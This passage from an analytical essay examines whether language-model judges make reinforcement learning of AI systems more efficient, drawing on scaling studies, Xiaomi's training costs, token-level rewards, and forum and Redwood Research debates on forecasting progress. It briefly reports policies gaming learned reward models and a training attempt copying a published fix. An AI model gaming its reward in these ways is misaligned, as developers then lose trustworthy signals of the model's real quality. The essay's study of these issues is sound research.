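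*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes conditions under which both sides can be right. The researchers pretrained small models on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the training problems were hard but within its reach. It could also transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting, as long as pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

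*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that training can draw out abilities a model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Rewards for correct answers raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards could not have taught the model any mathematics, so the training seems to have strengthened a habit it already had, such as working through problems in computer code. Random rewards did not work on Llama or OLMo models.

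*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a less favorable explanation, which is that the model had already seen the same test in pretraining. The evidence suggests this because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from the test, could often complete the wording exactly. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped. Both studies give reason to doubt any experiment that credits a judge with gains on this model. This applies to the endogenous reward that Li and colleagues read from a model's own probabilities, because they tested it by training the same Qwen model. Without a run on random rewards for comparison, it is unclear how much of its 5.8-point gain came from the reward's content.

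Apart from LIMA and the work on fine-tuning, this dispute concerns verifiable rewards. It provides evidence about the base model and the optimization, and it puts a limit on what a learned judge could add where a program can already check the answer. It provides very little evidence about tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can count correct attempts and a judge that recognized better answers might still improve the model a great deal.

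### Equal at predicting text, unequal in ability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that bear on the same dispute at a much larger scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for how well OpenAI's successive base models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the methods used to build modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on very large amounts of data. He adds that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on this kind of prediction (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

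Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss is measured on the base model, so later reinforcement learning does not affect it. If two models have equal losses but very different abilities, something other than text prediction must account for the difference.

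Several of Jared Kaplan's examples come from OpenAI's list. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
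| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The research group Epoch AI set the public version of this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When the index came out, the length of task a model could complete doubled roughly every 5 points, so 22 points would be more than four doublings. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

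The OpenAI models roughly fill three cells of a grid like the invented one above. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o and, according to OpenAI, similar later training. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. o3 predicts text about as well as GPT-4o but had far more reinforcement learning, and it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The missing cell is a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's reinforcement learning. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two improvements together would add 32 points, more or fewer.

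Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's text-prediction loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, which is more than a year of progress at that rate. Yet this improvement raised the capability score by less than half as much as the changes that led to o3.

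OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, so equal loss does not prove that two models have the same base. They could predict that code equally well and still differ in how accurately they answer questions about medicine or history. o1 and o3 also generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their lead comes from extra computation at the time of use, which they learned to exploit in training. Still, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, and it is hard to see what else could explain most of it.

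According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly sets the minimum for its abilities but not the maximum. This conflicts less with Pachocki's view than it seems to, because a good predictor may be necessary for o3's abilities without being enough to produce them. The figures show that a base model of a given quality can end up with very different abilities, but not that reinforcement learning could have taken a much worse base model to 149.

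Ivanov gives a broader estimate for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the recent progress in these models therefore seems to have come from something other than better text prediction. That half includes the effects of everything done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on better examples, imitation of stronger models and longer reasoning, so learned judges can account for only part of it. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

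When GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were OpenAI's newest models, text prediction had hardly improved, so the gains had to come from later training. But according to Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 takes about two months. Better base models are therefore again a strong candidate for explaining the gains in models from 2026.

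None of these figures measures RLHF. GPT-4o had already been trained with it, so the 22 points are in addition to whatever human feedback had contributed. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a base model, but the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from programs that check answers and how much from learned reward models. Hou and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had not disclosed the methods behind o1.

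## Does a language-model judge make reinforcement learning cheaper?

A training method is compute-efficient if it gains a lot of capability per unit of training compute. In reinforcement learning, each tenfold increase in compute often brings a similar gain, so researchers ask how many times more compute a run needs to reach a given score. A better judge could lower that number by improving the policy more at each step, and it could also raise the score at which further training stops helping. But the judge also uses compute, which reduces any saving.

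### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord's October 2025 essay argued that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. The estimate starts from OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which plot accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic scale:

1. When o1 had 100 times more compute to think about each problem, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%.
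2. When OpenAI trained it with 100 times more reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more training. The o3 chart agrees, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more thinking at the time of use would bring a similar gain.
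4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time does, so one GPT-sized step would take about a million times more of it.

The estimate of a million is much less certain than the 10,000, because it combines several rough conversion rates. If 100 times more thinking were enough to match a GPT-sized step, the estimate would fall from a million to 10,000. The o1 charts also had no numbers on the compute axis, and most of the evidence comes from one mathematics competition.

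Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it was a very small part of the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading laboratories were close to that point, and forecast that cheap scaling would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

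Because these runs used verifiable rewards, the estimate is a baseline that a learned judge might improve on.

### Fitted curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, replaced readings from charts with a fitted curve. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They measured the pass rate $R$ on 1,000 held-out problems as compute $C$ grew:

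$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the curve's steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave $A=0.645$ and $B=1.70$, and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. With that value of $B$, a fivefold increase in compute takes a run from 20% to 80% of its total gain. At ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the run has made 98% of the gain, and more compute adds almost nothing.

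Most of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed how fast a run approached its ceiling, $A$, but a few changed the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, computing the output layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the rewards. Some recipes did better at first and then leveled off lower. A larger Llama 4 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

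Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. With $L$ as the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong and $N$ as its number of parameters, they found

$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

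where $E(N)$ is a constant for each size. Fitting the base models up to 32 billion parameters gave $K_{\max}=0.152$ and $N_0=17.4$ billion, and predicted the results of the largest model well. By this formula, ten times more compute removes about 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% of those of a 72-billion-parameter one. Even an infinitely large model would lose only 30%.

Going from 20% to 80% correct cuts errors to a quarter. By the formula, an infinitely large model would need about 9,000 times more compute to do this, which is close to Ord's figure of 10,000. The match may be luck, since the best of these models reached only about 62% on the held-out problems. Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve with a $K_{\max}$ between 0.074 and 0.091, so they learned even less from each increase in compute.

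Neither study used a learned judge. Khatri and colleagues list judges that write out their reasoning, and rewards for partial progress, as future work. In their formula, a judge that helped the model learn faster would lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ or raise $B$, and one that recognized better answers might raise $A$.

### The forecast a year later

Later studies tested which curve predicts better. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve like Khatri's and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued to step 350, using almost twice the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted. So a chart that looks straight,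 like OpenAI's for o1, doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

Xiaomi gives unusually detailed costs in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its larger model has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Reinforcement learning on this model cost $2.6 million and raised its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model cost $0.9 million and raised its score from 48.7 to 65.7. Both scores rose steadily with spending.

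These runs don't test what happens after reinforcement learning overtakes pretraining in cost. Pretraining the larger model on 30 trillion tokens took about $7.6\times10^{24}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Assuming a GPU does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, pretraining cost roughly $10 million, four times as much as the reinforcement learning. Xiaomi was therefore probably still in the range where Ord expected scaling to be cheap.

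Ord based the forecast partly on the assumption that gains from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's base models have improved at predicting text much faster since February 2026. Better base models also make reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies compute in both stages and fits a law for how pretraining changes the learning curve in reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate of the gain from each tenfold increase in compute has therefore held up better than the prediction of an approaching limit, because the model that developers start from keeps changing.

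### How much a reward tells the policy

Ord blames the inefficiency on how little information the policy receives, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides for the same compute. If an answer passes with probability $p$, a pass/fail result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the policy passes half the time, and only 0.08 when it passes 1% of the time, because nearly every result is the failure that anyone would have expected. In Xiaomi's runs, one attempt at a task took 110,000 to 150,000 tokens on average. The policy writes the equivalent of a novel and receives at most one bit in return.

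Algorithms such as GRPO waste more compute, because they get no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. With 16 answers per problem and a 1% chance that each one passes, 85% of groups contain no passing answer. Developers filter these groups out, but only after generating them.

A judge can return more than pass or fail:

| Feedback | Most information per answer, in bits |
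|---|---|
| Pass or fail, when 1% pass | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, when half pass | 1 |
| Complete ranking of 16 answers | 2.8 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 |
| Yes or no on each of 10 criteria | 10 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for each of 500 tokens | 1,661 |

These are upper limits, and a judge that produced random scores would reach several of them. The value of the feedback depends on how much information it gives about the true quality of the answer. If half of the answers are good and a judge is right about 80% of them, each verdict gives 0.28 bits of information about quality. At least four such verdicts are needed to match one reliable test, even if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the mistakes all favor the same habit in the answers, more verdicts do not help.

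### From one verdict to token rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, try to get more out of a judge that checks answers against a rubric. Ordinarily, the whole answer shares a single reward, so training reinforces a misleading sentence along with the good advice around it. Their method divides the reward among the tokens:

1. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and outputs a verdict of true or false.
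2. If the verdict is true, a backward pass through the judge computes a gradient $\mathbf g_t$ for each token of the answer. It shows how small changes to the token's input vector $\mathbf e_t$ would change the probability of the verdict.
3. Multiplying the gradient by the vector gives $b_t$, an estimate of how much the token contributed to the verdict.
4. The contributions become shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward $r$.

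$$b_t=\mathbf g_t^{\top}\mathbf e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},\qquad r_t=\alpha_t\,r$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. If $\tau=1$ and a reward of 1 is split among four tokens with contributions of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the tokens receive about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Shares are always positive, so even a token that made a favorable verdict less likely gets a small reward.

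The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. A frozen copy of the starting policy served as the judge in training, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded the final answers.

| Policy | Before training | One reward per answer | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.4 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.5 | 47.8 | 51.1 |

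On HealthBench and another medical dataset, token rewards matched the score of ordinary training in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps. The gain seems to depend on giving the reward to the right tokens, because dividing it up did not help by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting tokens by the size of the gradient alone, measured in two ways. The smallest policy then scored 38.0 or 38.7 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 with one reward per answer. The paper presents these variants as improvements, but its comparison lists the untrained model's scores in the row for ordinary training.

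Cutting the number of steps also doesn't cut compute by the same proportion. Suppose the policy and the judge are the same size, each answer has ten criteria, and the judge rereads the answer for each one. If one reading takes one unit of compute, writing the answer takes about 1 unit, training on it 3 and judging it 10, for a total of 14. The backward passes add another unit for each criterion that the answer meets. If it meets five, a step takes 19 units instead of 14, and with 1.8 times fewer steps the run uses about 25% less compute. If it meets all ten, a step takes 24 units and the saving is only about 5%. This estimate ignores the length of the prompts and the fact that GPUs generate text less efficiently than they process it, but judging would take a large share of the compute however it was counted.

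A much larger judge made little difference. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, replacing the frozen copy with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised the HealthBench score from 44.5 to 45.9, even though a Qwen3 model of that size also graded the test. Token rewards had added 5 points without a better judge, so at least in this experiment, the way the researchers used the judge's representations mattered more than the richness of those representations.

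### The judge's share of the bill

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute of a run into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{learning}}+C_{\text{reward}}$$

Reinforcement learning uses compute to write answers (search), run the judge (reward) and update the policy (learning). If total compute is fixed, using more of it for judging leaves less for search and learning. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, with rewards from either simple rules or a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the policy.

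In the runs that earned the most reward, policy updates took about 72% of the compute with rule-based rewards but only 44% with the process reward model. The best policy trained with the process reward model answered 71.4% of test questions correctly, against 70.8% for the best one trained on final answers alone. The test had 500 questions, so the difference is three questions and could easily be chance. Where a program can check the answer, a judge that uses a lot of compute may add almost no accuracy.

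Xiaomi got more from its judge. For most of its coding tasks, a language-model judge examines all the attempts at a task side by side, reads the code and can run further tests. It ranks the attempts that pass the original tests, preferring precise changes that don't affect the rest of the program, and the ranking shifts credit among them. If two of four attempts pass, each passing attempt would normally get an advantage (the number that sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces it) of 0.5, and each failing one −0.5. If the judge gives one of the passing attempts half the quality factor of the other, their advantages become about 0.67 and 0.33. The total for the passing attempts stays the same, and the judge cannot turn a failure into a success.

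When the company trained its smaller model on code without this judge, attempts quickly became longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With the judge, length grew slowly and the pass rate kept rising through step 52. Shorter attempts take less compute to generate and train on, so a judge can save more compute than it uses, even if it gives the policy no new information about correctness. The judge also cancels the reward when it finds that an attempt copied a published fix.

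In the larger model's run, judging took 12.7% of the cost, or about $330,000. If judging takes a share $g$ of the cost, the judge breaks even when each dollar spent on the rest of the run achieves $1/(1-g)$ times as much as it would without the judge. Here that is about 1.15 times, which is a small improvement, but *MiMo-V2.6* does not report a comparison at equal cost.

Judges also replace human labels, which saves money rather than compute. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs about $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations to read 2,000 tokens. On the GPU assumed earlier, this takes 0.7 seconds and costs about 0.04 cents. A person who spends two minutes on the same comparison costs 24 cents at the US minimum wage, about 600 times as much. A judge that writes out long reasoning costs more, but people could not read the roughly 25,000 attempts that each of Xiaomi's training steps produced.

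Labels from AI judges are cheap, but they introduce new errors. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, and the order of the answers can change their choice. Developers can reduce the effect of order by judging each pair twice, but this doubles the cost.

### Tasks without an automatic check

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward models behind RLHF "just a vibe check". Karpathy argued that they reward what people seem to like and that a policy soon learns to game them, so developers cannot train against them for long. In a game like Go, by contrast, the reward is for winning, which is the actual goal. Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because rewards are so hard to define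 for tasks like summarizing an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

Developers have since solved part of this problem by avoiding reward models. Khatri and colleagues recount that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning without a reward model. Tests can also check much of the work of rewriting code, and coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's training tasks. Summaries and jokes still have no such test. Karpathy's warning about gaming still applies to many learned judges, including some that reason before giving a verdict.

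Gains on checkable tasks do not reliably spread to other tasks. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved code and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems and found that many scores in other subjects rose for one model and fell for the other. A developer who wants better writing or medical advice probably has to reward those things directly.

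No cheaper program can score such tasks, so the alternatives to a language-model judge are human feedback, imitation of good examples, or no training on the task at all. Xiaomi uses judges for visual design, which made up 13% of its tasks. The judge first checks that each page works and follows the instructions, then compares the designs to find the clearly better and worse ones.

Xiaomi is more cautious in its security tasks, where the policy has to trigger a specific bug in a program. It rejected language-model judges there because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt. Instead, it uses a program that compares the type and location of the crash with the known bug, which costs almost nothing and always gives the same result.

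No published study has measured a curve like Khatri's for judged rewards at a similar scale. The curve might also have a different shape, because a stable run with a reliable check levels off, but with an imperfect judge, true quality can peak and then fall. There is then no compute figure for reaching a quality above that peak.

### What a better judge cannot change

Generating the answers and training on them accounted for 87.3% of the cost of Xiaomi's larger run, so even a free judge would have saved only the remaining 12.7% on each step. Any greater saving has to come from fewer steps or shorter answers.

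A better judge also cannot reward an answer that the policy never writes, but training can make rare successes more common. Cheng and colleagues tested their Qwen model on BoxNet, a planning task, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On most of the mathematics tests, however, the trained model did better than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts.

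The researchers then looked at how the model solved 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 answers from the original model. The original model may already have used these strategies occasionally, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can make it solve either more or fewer problems in a given number of attempts.

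A judge that gives credit for partial progress can make a difficult answer easier to reach. If a proof needs three ideas and the policy has an independent 10% chance of finding each, it finds all three in about one of every thousand attempts. A pass/fail check rewards only that attempt, while a judge that recognizes each idea can reward 27% of attempts. But if the policy has no realistic chance of finding one of the ideas, the judge can reward only the other two.

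## Is the effect already in the record of past progress?

The argument about better judges and the objection to it both come from the comments under Ord's October 2025 essay. A commenter called Matt accepted Ord's calculations but doubted that past efficiency was a good guide to the future. Matt argued that laboratories keep their reinforcement learning methods secret and that researchers rarely publish their failures. Matt also said that language models could now serve as reward models, that tasks with automatic checks now let models practice without human graders, and that laboratories now had far more compute for experiments.

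Another commenter, Yarrow, asked why any of this would make reinforcement learning dramatically more efficient. "Hasn't RLHF been used on LLMs since before the first version of ChatGPT?" If so, about three years of data should already reflect any gain in efficiency, and the same goes for tasks with automatic checks. Researchers can try out an idea on a few GPUs, so good ideas may be scarcer than compute. Yarrow also asked why a breakthrough should be more likely now than at any other time in the past ten years.

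Matt called this the strongest counterargument so far and responded by dividing reinforcement learning into two phases. The first taught models style and good behavior, produced ChatGPT, and probably accounts for most of the public data. The second makes models more capable, as with o1, and might scale very differently. Matt's proposed test was whether systems trained by reinforcement learning would make substantial gains within 18 to 24 months. Such gains would suggest efficiency improvements that outsiders could not see, while a lack of them would mean the skeptics were right.

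The distinction between the two phases gives no reason to discount Ord's estimate. Ord's curves come from o1 and o3, which belong to the capability phase by Matt's own definition, although Matt later described the estimate as a picture of the style phase. The distinction does reveal a gap in Yarrow's reply, because the runs behind those curves did not use a learned judge.

### The objection as an argument

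Yarrow's reply is a question rather than a proof, but it suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Developers trained language models against language-model judges before ChatGPT.
2. The record that a forecaster extends comes from models trained in this way.
3. Judges will add about as much to progress next year as they did in a typical year of the record.

If all three are true, a forecaster who extends the record should add nothing extra for judges.

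The premise about dates is true, since OpenAI was training language models with human feedback in 2019. Ord's curves don't come from models trained this way, but the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has come from them since at least March 2023. The frontier model then was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

But RLHF can be part of every model in the record without contributing to the growth in scores. If every model since GPT-4 had learned from an equally good judge, judges would have raised all the scores and added nothing to the difference between one year and the next. Judges can make the trend steeper only if they improve or are used more heavily. So we can infer from RLHF's long use that past *levels* of capability include its effect, but we can infer little about the rate of progress.

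The premise about next year is the weakest. Nobody has measured how much judges contributed in a typical year, and the methods changed during the period. Trained reasoning judges, for example, date from 2025. Whether that matters depends on how the contribution of judges changed over time.

### Level, slope and curve

A toy model with invented numbers shows the possibilities. A capability score starts at 100 and rises by 8 points a year for reasons unrelated to judges. By year $t$, judges have added $J(t)$ points:

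$$S(t)=100+8t+J(t)$$

The table gives four versions of $J$. The forecast extends a straight line from year 0 through year 4.

| What judges add | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Forecast for year 5 | Actual year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points, once, in year 1 | 100 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 | 150 | 148 |
| 2 points every year | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 150 |
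| More each year ($t^2/2$ in total) | 100 | 108.5 | 118 | 128.5 | 140 | 150 | 152.5 |
| Nothing until year 5, then 6 points | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 | 146 |

If judges give a one-time gain, the objection is right but understates the problem. The current level already includes the gain, but the jump in year 1 also makes the average slope steeper, so the forecast is too high. A forecaster who used only years 1 to 4 would get the correct answer, 148.

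If the gain from judges is steady, the forecast of 150 is exactly right. A forecaster who adds another 2 points a year for judges counts them twice, because the trend of 10 points a year already includes them. Over five years, this mistake makes the forecast 10 points too high, which is equal to a full year of progress.

Matt's argument works only if one of the last two rows applies. If the contribution grows every year, a straight line fitted to past progress misses that growth, though a curve could capture it. If judges don't help at all until they reach a certain quality, which might happen if a policy could exploit any judge below it, no curve fitted to the years before they reach it includes the effect.

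The steady and growing cases are hard to tell apart while they are happening. In the table they never differ by more than 2 points before year 5. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the top public model on the ECI in the summer of 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. With margins that wide, five yearly scores would not be enough to tell which case was true. So we can't tell from the record whether a gain is already in the slope unless someone measures the judges' contribution separately.

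### The case that such advances are priced in

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more general version of the objection in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt was responding to a different hope, that reinforcement learning had so far used poor training environments (tasks together with the means of scoring attempts at them) and that progress would jump once laboratories got good ones. Greenblatt replied that better environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements would matter a great deal but would help continue the existing trend rather than cause a jump above it.

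On this view, a smooth trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances. Each one seems enormous to the people working on it, and progress would slow down without new ones. The trend therefore includes the rate at which laboratories find such advances, even though it can't include an advance nobody has made yet. This answers the objection to Yarrow that reasoning judges are too new to be in the data. In the toy model, the 10 points a year might come from a different invention every year, each of which then stops helping. A new kind of judge would be next year's invention, and progress would still be 10 points.

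Changing priorities may not speed up progress, because a laboratory that moves staff to build environments or judges takes them away from work that was probably almost as useful. Greenblatt thought progress would rise above the trend only if the neglected work turned out to be much better than the alternatives, and saw little public evidence of that.

Greenblatt allowed for several exceptions:

- **A massive breakthrough.** Greenblatt counted perhaps two in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image recognition network AlexNet, and possibly generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That suggests roughly one every ten years, though Greenblatt would also accept one every seven or twenty.
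- **A threshold.** AI systems might become able to build good environments by themselves. Greenblatt expected this to come on gradually, since they would be useful assistants before they could work alone.
- **A different curve.** The trend might level off, or speed up by its nature.
- **Fewer mistakes.** Laboratories often botch their largest training runs, and might stop. But even using compute four times as effectively would be worth only about half a year of progress.

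The estimated rate of breakthroughs roughly answers Yarrow's question about timing. At one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 10%. With the other two rates, it is between 5% and 13%. These figures cover breakthroughs of every kind, so the chance of one in judges is smaller.

Greenblatt also discussed better verification, which is the closest of these cases to a better judge. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are proofs in ordinary language. The result was rumored to come from a large internal advance in checking such proofs. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real and might help with qualities that tests miss, such as clean code. But many ways of checking proofs would not carry over to software, and Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same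 advance. Greenblatt estimated that the advance was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress in software engineering by AI agents, but remarked that a gain of that size feels huge from the inside.

### What Greenblatt got wrong

Greenblatt's forecasts had already become more cautious once. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress. By August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. That made it reasonable to doubt the next prediction of a large jump.

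Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published that spring, made the correction in the other direction. Several new models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and some had completed software projects that would take a person months. Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt also now expected progress in 2026 to be much faster than in 2025, rather than slightly slower.

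The main error concerned tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected models to handle tasks of this kind about 4 times as long as those they could manage in a standard test suite, but the ratio seemed to be about 20. According to the post, Greenblatt had underestimated how much automatic checks help. Developers can train models against them, and a finished model can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely, so each doubling of task length becomes easier than the last.

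This is a real case of an effect that grew faster than the trend, like the third row of the toy model, but it came from easy verification rather than learned judges. Greenblatt reported that taste and judgment, the qualities that would depend most on a learned judge, were still poor in many fields and improving substantially more slowly than general skill at acting as an agent. One explanation in the post is that these qualities come mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field, and carry over poorly to other fields.

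So the argument that past progress already reflects the effect is a good default, though it failed in one area within a year. There, the mechanism was specific and people could see it at work in finished projects, but nothing comparable has happened for language models used as judges.

### Progress up to December 2026

The standard test suite in Greenblatt's comparison belongs to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. METR times experts on the tasks or estimates how long they would take, runs the model on them, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and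 cybersecurity, and a program can score them all.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 210 days, or grew about 3.3 times per year. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the time horizon would grow about 6.5 times per year.

METR warned in May 2026 that this measure was unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

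Scores on the ECI have more room to rise. According to Epoch AI, its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The best score was 150.3 in October 2025, when Ord published the essay. It reached 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten that by the start of August. The gain over those ten months was 12 points, or about 15 a year. Public models therefore stayed close to the faster trend that was already under way during the forum exchange.

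The strongest evidence of further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

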